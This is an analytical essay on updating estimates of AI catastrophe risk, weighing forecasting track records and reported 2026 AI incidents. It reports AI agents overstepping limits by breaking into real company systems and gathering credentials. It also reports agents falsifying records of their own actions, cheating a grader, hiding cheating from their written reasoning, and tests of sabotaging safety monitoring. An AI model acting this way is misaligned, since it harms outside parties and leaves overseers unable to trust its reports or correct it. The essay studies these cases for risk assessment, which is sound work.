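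The hopeful argument is that small disasters are usually more common than large ones, so a smaller AI disaster would probably come first, and people would respond before a much larger one could happen. The experts in MIT's Delphi study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also expected pragmatic measures to reduce the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from 18 to five, although all 24 risks would still have more than a 5% chance.

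The expectation that society will respond to warnings can justify a moderate reduction in the estimate more easily than a very low estimate. Suppose powerful AI would have a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe if nobody responded to warnings. A response that worked half the time would cut the risk to 5%. To cut it to 0.1%, the response would have to work 99% of the time. Someone who puts the risk that low probably needs another reason, such as doubting that AI would be so dangerous in the first place.

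The main argument against relying on warnings is that there may not be enough time between a small disaster and a large one. If time horizons kept doubling every three and a half months, they would double almost seven times before a law that took two years came into force, and AI could then handle tasks more than a hundred times as long. The trend may not last, but a slow response would matter most in the panel's rapid scenario.

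There may also be no useful warning, if Nate Soares is right that people would rarely survive a trillion-dollar AI disaster. Or the warning may come from a different kind of failure. If an AI error caused a power failure, a government could sensibly require better backup systems, but these would do little to stop an AI system that had hidden its aims during testing.

It isn't obvious whether an AI accident or a restriction on AI should raise or lower an estimate. An accident shows that AI can do serious harm, which is a reason to worry more, but it may also make people more careful. A restriction might reduce the risk and still be a bad sign, because governments are more likely to impose one after seeing something alarming.

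Forecasters also have to account for what they already expected. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 5%, sees a 50% chance of a restriction by 2030, and would lower the estimate to 4% if it came. That forecaster has to raise the estimate to 6% if 2030 passes without one.

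## What does misbehaviour in today's AI systems show about the risk?

In 2026, AI systems broke into real companies' computers, falsified records of their own actions and cheated in training without mentioning it. The Bayes factor for each event depends on how likely it was under two hypotheses. One is that advanced AI will be dangerously misaligned, meaning it will pursue aims its makers didn't intend and can't correct in time. The other is that this misbehaviour comes from ordinary faults that engineers can fix.

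### Break-ins during security tests

In an alignment assessment in September 2026, Anthropic analysed cybersecurity tests in which four versions of its Claude model gained access to outside systems. Each test required the model to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and then entered a real security company's database.

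Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. Its researchers then re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped after recognising a real company, but when the researchers re-ran it from that point, it stopped only about one time in twenty.

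Anthropic now attributes the misbehaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide evidence.

Both hypotheses predicted something like what happened. Companies train models to finish tasks, and these models had been told to attack something, so an ordinary fault could easily have led to the break-ins. The re-runs of Mythos 5 fit dangerous misalignment better, because clearer evidence should have stopped a model that was simply mistaken about where it was.

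The Hugging Face incident was much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents that it meant to keep isolated began to communicate with each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. The attack didn't improve their scores, because OpenAI's scorer didn't include the check they were trying to evade.

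Unlike Anthropic's models, these agents did work on concealment. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained false records of what an agent had done, though always on a small scale. (The investigators had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.)

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for what they called the "collective". In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, explained that many agents already expected to fail and so had less to lose, which weakens the evidence that they had a goal beyond the assigned task. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment later backed out of running a version itself because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

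OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains the behaviour in fairly ordinary terms. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. One of the training runs behind the main model involved had also reinforced complex cheating, which increased during the run.

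A company can try to fix all of this by removing broken tasks and rewarding models for stopping. Some agents also refused to join the attack, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "clearly unethical", which would be surprising if every copy of the model shared a hidden aim. A reader could accept the whole explanation and still be alarmed that such familiar faults led to coordinated attacks and falsified records.

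### Pleasing the grader

It is hard to tell a model's aims from good behaviour alone. A model that tries to do what its developers want behaves the same as one that tries to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to distinguish the two.

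The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from an earlier and a later stage of one training run, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which a grader rewards finishing tasks and company leaders prefer honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finished tasks. The researchers then gave every copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

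| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

A model that followed the company's leaders would have shown the opposite pattern. The gap is large for this task, but the trend varied in strength across the study's other coding tests, and the researchers make no claims about situations they didn't test. A sceptic could also have predicted that a model trained on rewards, with no safety training, would learn to pursue them.

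The increase during training is harder for a sceptic to dismiss. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow in future models, because developers are greatly expanding this kind of training and more capable models can more easily work out what a grader will reward.

### Google's two results

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a worrying result from a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26% (figures quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned cheating about as often at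 the end as at the beginning.

This is weak evidence about advanced AI, because almost any system that loses points for mentioning something might learn not to mention it. But it makes other evidence less reliable, since researchers learn about the motives of misbehaving models largely from the models' written reasoning. Anthropic's finding that its models weren't hiding anything also rests partly on that reasoning.

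Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report the reassuring result that the model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. These tests, called honeypots, give a model a realistic chance to do something a well-behaved model would have no reason to do, such as tamper with the software that monitors it.

Small changes to these tests can greatly change the results. In tests of earlier Gemini models, reported in *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, removing one threatening sentence cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. In a simulation by Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a fictional research project at Google DeepMind. Google's newer model may be better behaved, or Google's tests may not have included the conditions that lead to sabotage.

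If a dangerous model would pass any given test as easily as a safe one, a pass has a Bayes factor of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger asked whether a deceptive, misaligned model would have produced the same results as those in Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4. The blogger strongly doubted that Claude 4 was such a model, but based very little of that doubt on the report's evidence.

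### Why people disagree about the Bayes factors

Two careful readers could accept all these facts and still assign them very different Bayes factors. The table gives invented figures for a worried reader and a sceptical one. In each pair of percentages, the first is the probability of the finding if advanced AI will be dangerously misaligned, and the second is its probability if the faults are fixable.

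| Finding | Worried reader | Factor | Sceptical reader | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into real systems | 60%, 20% | 3 | 60%, 50% | 1.2 |
| Agents attack Hugging Face together | 40%, 10% | 4 | 40%, 32% | 1.25 |
| The later o3 follows its grader | 80%, 40% | 2 | 80%, 64% | 1.25 |
| Silent cheating increases in Google's run | 90%, 90% | 1 | 90%, 90% | 1 |
| Gemini 4 doesn't sabotage monitoring | 72%, 90% | 0.8 | 45%, 90% | 0.5 |
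| Product | | 19 | | 0.94 |

Suppose both readers started at 40%, the probability Joseph Carlsmith gives to safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones. If they simply multiplied the factors, the worried reader would move to 93% and the sceptical one to 38%. On the first three findings, they disagree only about how often a fixable technology would misbehave in these ways.

Sceptics can fairly point out that testers go looking for misbehaviour. Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in 1% of test scenarios and a fixable one in 0.2%. In 1,000 scenarios, the dangerous model would almost certainly misbehave at least once, but the fixable one would have an 86% chance of doing so too. The mere fact that a model misbehaved at least once would therefore have a Bayes factor of less than 1.2 in favour of the model being dangerous. How often it misbehaved would be more informative, since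 testers should expect about ten examples from the dangerous model and two from the fixable one.

Real rates are hard to interpret, however. Anthropic notes that its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, and that nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. This objection applies less to the break-ins, because the companies were measuring hacking skill and weren't trying to make their models attack outsiders.

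Readers can also disagree about whether today's results apply to stronger systems. A more capable model might be better at recognising a real company and leaving it alone, or at recognising tests and behaving well only during them. The less today's results apply to advanced AI, the closer every factor in the table should be to 1, including those for reassuring results.

Evidence of misalignment also has a smaller effect on the probability of catastrophe, because other things would still have to go wrong. A Bayes factor of 2 would raise Carlsmith's 40% to 57%. If his other figures stayed the same, his overall estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.3%.

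### Five findings or one?

Five findings with a Bayes factor of 2 each would have a combined factor of 2⁵, or 32, if they were independent under each hypothesis. These findings probably aren't independent, because several may come from the same flaw in training, which teaches models to get high scores by cheating.

Suppose this flaw has an 80% chance of being present if advanced AI will be dangerously misaligned and a 40% chance if its faults are fixable. With the flaw, each finding has a 90% chance of appearing, and without it, 10%. The Bayes factor for one finding is

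(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 1.8

Multiplying five such factors gives about 17. But the correct factor for seeing all five is

(0.8 × 0.9⁵ + 0.2 × 0.1⁵) / (0.4 × 0.9⁵ + 0.6 × 0.1⁵) ≈ 2.0

In this example, two findings are enough to make the flaw almost certain, and further findings add very little. Someone who started at 40% should move to 57%. Multiplying their odds by 32 would wrongly take them to 96%.

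Anthropic has some experimental evidence for a shared cause. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its ordinary models in it. None of them attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. The four Claude incidents all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they shouldn't count as four separate findings.

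OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models separately and both had break-ins, which makes it less likely that either company's problem was a one-off mistake.

### Evidence that the faults are fixable

People have used AI widely for years without a catastrophe. This is good evidence that ordinary training works fairly well in ordinary use, and it should reassure anyone who expected systems like today's to cause a catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence about advanced AI, because people on both sides of the debate over AI risk mostly expected no catastrophe at this stage.

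Serious incidents also seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found only the four it already knew about. But fewer than 2% of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access, and in most of the rest the model probably couldn't have done this kind of harm. The search therefore doesn't show that the chance of misbehaviour is one in 120 million.

The strongest evidence that the faults are fixable is that companies have already reduced some of them. Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulations and tested eight models, listed here roughly from oldest to newest:

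| Model | Took a severely harmful action in a hacking test | Tried to leave its closed test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the test environment have clearly become less common. The hacking test is less encouraging because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 4.6, so much of the apparent improvement comes from comparing them with an unusually bad model. They took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

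Anthropic also tested a fix by giving a version of Mythos 5 from the middle of training more exercises that rewarded it for accepting limits. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the worst, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The finished Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the final model's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. Employees also found the version without them much more usable. The company now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. The fault therefore seems at least partly fixable, but a company may still choose a less safe version of a model because people prefer using it.

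OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This suggests that precautions around a model can matter as much as its training.

The main doubt about these improvements comes from the study of o3. Højmark and colleagues warn that correcting a reward-seeking model may only teach it what graders want in particular situations. Its test scores would then improve even though its aims hadn't changed.

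### Where the 2023 crux stands

The 2023 study of the concerned and the sceptics found that the best question for narrowing their disagreement was whether, by 2030, testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Around that time, Barnes's *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did* described tests of whether GPT-4 and an early Claude could gain resources and evade human oversight. Barnes judged that such systems weren't yet capable enough to pose very large risks.

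As of early December 2026, no testing organisation appears to have answered yes, but AI has come much closer to a yes on at least one part of the question. The agents in the Hugging Face incident gathered passwords and other credentials and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Claude Mythos 5 also looked, without success, for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

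There is less evidence on the other two parts. OpenAI's timeline of the incident doesn't include a model copying itself to outside machines. The agents broke into private computing clusters, which had seemed much harder than restarting copies on other machines, but nobody has reported that they restarted copies. The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, so those agents didn't avoid being switched off, though they may not have tried.

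Experts' descriptions of the danger have also changed. The *2026 International AI Safety Report*, which Scribner cites, concluded that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, but it came out before the summer's incidents. In August, OpenAI wrote that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", though it meant incidents much smaller than humanity losing control. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's analysis of how its models might cause a catastrophe, says current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them.

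The 2023 forecasts suggest how much this should matter. Yael, one of the concerned participants, started at 22.9% and expected to move to 30.5% after a yes or 19.4% after a no. If recent events have raised her chance of a yes to 70%, her estimate should now be

0.7 × 30.5% + 0.3 × 19.4% ≈ 27%

The median sceptic started at 0.1%, gave a yes only a 1% chance and would have moved to 1% after a yes. If a yes now has a 50% chance, the sceptic's estimate should rise about fivefold, to just over 0.5%. Yael's would rise by less than a fifth, mainly because the sceptic had thought a yes so much less likely. Both calculations assume that the incidents affect the estimates only by making a yes more likely.

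Another question from the study was whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system that had sought power. OpenAI quarantined the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, which might come close to meeting that description. Whether it does would depend on the question's detailed criteria and on whether collecting credentials to cheat on a test counts as seeking power.

### Who has changed their mind

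The mathematician Timothy Gowers has given one of the fullest accounts of changing his mind about AI risk. In a long conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, he mainly argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and that it wasn't clear it had any. By October 2026, he thought his earlier arguments were the kind that would make people who had studied the subject properly roll their eyes. He took the danger more seriously than before but was still too uncertain to recommend a particular position. He had recently learned about some of the more disturbing details of the Hugging Face incident and had also read Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the evidence and how much from the arguments.

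Anthropic changed its mind about its own incidents between July and September. It decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and that known faults could have more severe consequences than it had thought. It still didn't consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Cotra said the incident might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get".

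Geoffrey Hinton's estimate doesn't seem to have changed. He put the risk at 10–20% in June 2024 and, as Scribner reports, gave the same range on CNN in August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. The range is wide, so his estimate could have changed slightly within it. Hinton also said that anyone who gives such a figure is just reporting a gut feeling.

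Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, saw the attack on his company as confirmation of a view he already held. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he said it proved that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and he called for all defenders to have broad access to AI. Someone who wanted to restrict who can use powerful models could have cited the same attack in support.

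## How accurate have forecasts about AI been, and whose should carry weight?

People can accept the same evidence and still choose very different Bayes factors, so it would help to know whose judgement about AI has been good in the past. Nobody can yet score the forecasts of catastrophe by 2050 or 2100, but many forecasts about AI's abilities can now be checked. In most of the panels and surveys, forecasters expected less progress than occurred.

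### The 2022 tournament's first results

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants had given to four results in AI:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
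| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (understanding long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If we treat each group as one forecaster, the experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives a Bayes factor of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. That is too high because all four results depend on how fast language models improved after 2022. The right factor is probably closer to 4.

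The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, partly because the superforecasters did better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups expected far more carbon capture than happened, and the experts were further off. A habit of expecting slow change would have made forecasts more accurate for hydrogen but less accurate for AI.

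Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to trust a panel's median over a famous person's number. These results don't help much with extinction, because the first algorithm would always predict survival and the second has no trend to extend.

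The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of several catastrophic risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. A weak link could still exist, since 38 questions are few and the participants' scores were close together. But these results don't show that the best forecasters are more or less worried than the others.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

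### A better year

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in AI-related careers, predicted the values of several measures at the end of that year.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
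| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks and slightly too optimistic about a third. Their task was easier than that of the tournament's participants because they were forecasting about one year ahead rather than nearly three. Three-quarters of them also gave more than a 10% chance that machines that outperform people at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

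Few sceptics took part, so the group's success doesn't show that worried people forecast better than sceptics. Participants who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

The survey also asked forecasters how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of its models' abilities in three risky areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but they were the closest the survey came to forecasting catastrophe, and the forecasters showed no obvious skill at them.

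The forecasters' worst miss was on weapons. According to Epoch AI, many doubted that a model could invent a new kind of threat, which seems to have been right. But the rating could also rise if a model gave useful help to people with only basic training, and they didn't expect a model to do that.

### The 5% forecast

According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. On 8 September, OpenAI's agents solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million.

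In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to solve a second problem, proving the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had reported that Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related question.

Forecasters can be excused for a single surprise at 5%, but earlier forecasts had erred in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers from December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

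The forecasters also seem to have learned slowly. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts on 6 October, each solving a well-known open problem, yet the Riemann proof came as a huge surprise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that only a week earlier forecasters had expected it in 2035. Yudkowsky acknowledges that they had an excuse, since until then AI might have been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

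Todd's account of his mistakes suggests why people keep underestimating AI progress. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who adds two points for each such step will guess far too low. Experience may make the underestimates worse. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next few months but may be a bad one for the next few decades.

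Some people have expected AI to advance faster than it did. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, recalls that in April 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any human by around the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker of prominent public predictions, counts that one as missed, along with three of the other four it has settled. These records don't really conflict with those from the surveys, because the tracker covers the most prominent predictions, many of them by company leaders, while the surveys draw on panels. Todd found that what company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

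### What the underestimates imply for risk

Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities should expect powerful AI sooner. How much they should raise their estimate of catastrophe depends on why it was low. Someone who gave 0.4% because they thought AI would stay weak for decades should raise it a good deal, but someone who gave 0.4% because they thought killing everyone is very hard should barely change it, even if AI proves the Riemann hypothesis.

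The AI results could also change whom a reader trusts. Suppose a reader had trusted the tournament's AI specialists and superforecasters equally, and so averaged their forecasts of extinction by 2100, 3% and 0.38%, to get 1.7%. If the AI results favour the specialists by a factor of 4, the reader should give them 80% of the weight, which raises the average to 2.5%. The inflated factor of 65 would raise it to 3.0%. Even this modest change assumes that people who were right about benchmarks are equally likely to be right about extinction, and the near-zero correlations don't support that.

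Risk also depends on politics, economics and what people decide to do, and forecasters who did well on AI have done less well on these. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an admired set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo. His technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but his political and cultural predictions mostly didn't. The people Epoch AI studied expected more public concern about technology than there was. If forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how soon society will react, the danger is greater than they think. But they could just as easily be wrong about society in the other direction, and a single question about public opinion isn't enough to tell which.

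### Scoring forecasts by other forecasts

The tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring to encourage care on questions that nobody can score in time. This method rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Participants give their own probability and also guess the median answer of some group, and the organisers can check that guess as soon as the tournament closes. The hope is that careful people who research the same question will get close to the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to do the research too.

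Suppose the penalty is the squared gap between a participant's guess g and the group's median m. The expected penalty is smallest when

g = the value of m that the participant expects on average

Under the Brier score, a participant's best answer is their own belief p. The best answer under this method is the same only when the participant expects the group to think as they do. A biologist might learn of an unpublished experiment that raises their estimate of some danger from 1% to 10%. If nobody else in the group has heard of it, the biologist should still guess 1% to score well. The method therefore does not reward knowledge that others lack, which is often the most useful thing a forecaster can contribute.

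It can't correct a shared mistake either, and someone who privately believes 20% can score perfectly by knowing that superforecasters tend to say 0.4%.

Some evidence supports reciprocal scoring: the Forecasting Research Institute notes that people who do well at it also tend to be more accurate about the near future, though whether this extends to the distant future is unclear. In the tournament, the fifth of superforecasters who were best at it put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. This is weak evidence that better forecasters worry less, because people often assume that others think as they do, so those who already share the typical view will find it easiest to guess. Accuracy about real events, which doesn't have this problem, was not linked to low estimates.

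### Hinton's two numbers

People can predict what others think without agreeing with them. Geoffrey Hinton, however, lowered his own estimate of the risk from above 50% to 10–20% because of other people's opinions.

Hinton hasn't given a formula, but a rough calculation shows how much he must be deferring. Suppose his own view is 50%, other researchers say 5%, and he ends at 15%. If he takes a weighted average, with weight w on his own view,

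w × 50% + (1 − w) × 5% = 15%

then w is about 22%. If he averages the logarithms of the odds instead, which is another common way to combine forecasts, w is about 41%. So the same two numbers could mean that he gives other people most of the say or only slightly more than half.

Hinton has good reasons to defer to others. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, puts the risk below 0.01%, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. AI Forecast Ledger also counts Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 as a miss. That miss is little evidence about extinction, but it shows that he can be right about how powerful a technology is and still be wrong about how soon it will replace people.

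The case against deferring to others is that they may know less. If Hinton has found a real flaw in other people's reasons for not worrying, averaging their estimates with his makes his less accurate. If everyone defers, information can also be lost. Suppose five people believe 50%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 5%, an average of 14%. If the first person moves halfway to the median twice, announcing 27.5% and then about 16%, the average falls to about 7%, although nobody has learned anything.

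Hinton usefully gives two numbers: one above 50%, which reflects his own judgement, and one of 10–20%, which also takes account of other people's. The first is better for combining with other people's judgements, because the second already includes them, while the second shows what odds he would bet at. Most public figures give only one number and don't say which kind it is.

### AI forecasters reach the human level

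Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, described this disagreement when superforecasters were still modestly ahead of AI on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test.

By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had matched superforecasters in May on the benchmark's questions about regularly updated data, such as share prices. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster on the benchmark's other questions,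 which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

The institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasts in 2024, that it relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts, and that the margins of error overlap. It planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is much more critical. The company sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better. Some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are questions about data. The forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so it may have done little more than copy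 them.

Dominus (2026) checked that last worry against the August leaderboard. Of the 527 forecasters tested, 442 did worse on market questions than the market price they had been given, and none clearly beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. Parity between the best AI and the best people on those questions therefore means that both did about as well as a price they could have copied. Data questions come with no market price, so copying can't explain the results on them.

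Other contests also suggest that AI is close to the top human level. Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and an AI came third. For questions that resolve within months, it seems fair to trust a good AI forecaster about as much as a good human one.

Extinction by 2100 is a very different question, with no reliable market price and very little data. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters think AI does worse where data are sparse. Alexander, an enthusiast for AI forecasters, asked two of them how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI, with a way to verify compliance. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He thought the question was outside what they were good at and kept hoping for a treaty, but admitted that it looked bad to reject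 their forecasts the first time they challenged his worldview.

### What AI models say about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) in September (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). AIRO asks four leading AI models for the probability of various disasters and publishes the median of their answers. The institute picks the models with the highest scores on an index of AI capability, allowing one from each family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model searches the web on its own and gives a short explanation with its numbers (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The process repeats every week.

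These were the medians on 10 September 2026 for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

| Cause | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Anything, including AI | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The models' median estimate of the risk from AI by 2050 is three times the 2% that LEAP's experts gave. Subtracting the AI risk from the total leaves 2.5% for other causes by 2050 according to the models and 2.2% according to the experts, so the models don't simply give higher estimates of risk in general.

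The figures also imply that the annual risk from AI will rise and then fall. It is 0.01% over the first 12 months, averages nearly 0.3% a year between 2030 and 2050, and drops to about half that between 2050 and 2100.

For 2050, the four models' answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. If that median is the average of the middle two answers, as is usual, both must be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models therefore gave similar answers, and Opus 5's was lower. Anthropic made both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, so differences between companies can't fully explain the gap.

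AIRO also examines how the risk changes if AI improves faster than expected. Each model predicts the top score on the capability index six months ahead, then makes a new forecast of the risk assuming a score to which it gives only a one-in-four chance of being beaten. The forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. This conditional forecast doesn't show that faster progress would cause the extra risk. But AI forecasters as well as human ones gave the 5% forecast on the Millennium problems, and if AIRO's models also underestimate AI, their estimates of the risk may be somewhat low.

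The four models also come from only two companies and were trained on much of the same text, so their forecasts are far from independent. They can find other people's forecasts during their research, so their 6% may partly repeat what humans have already published. Some of what they find will be wrong. For example, the institute says in its own launch post that Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but his figure was for a vaguer outcome and had no deadline. Training may also have influenced how the models describe AI risk, and nobody has shown whether it raises or lowers their forecasts.

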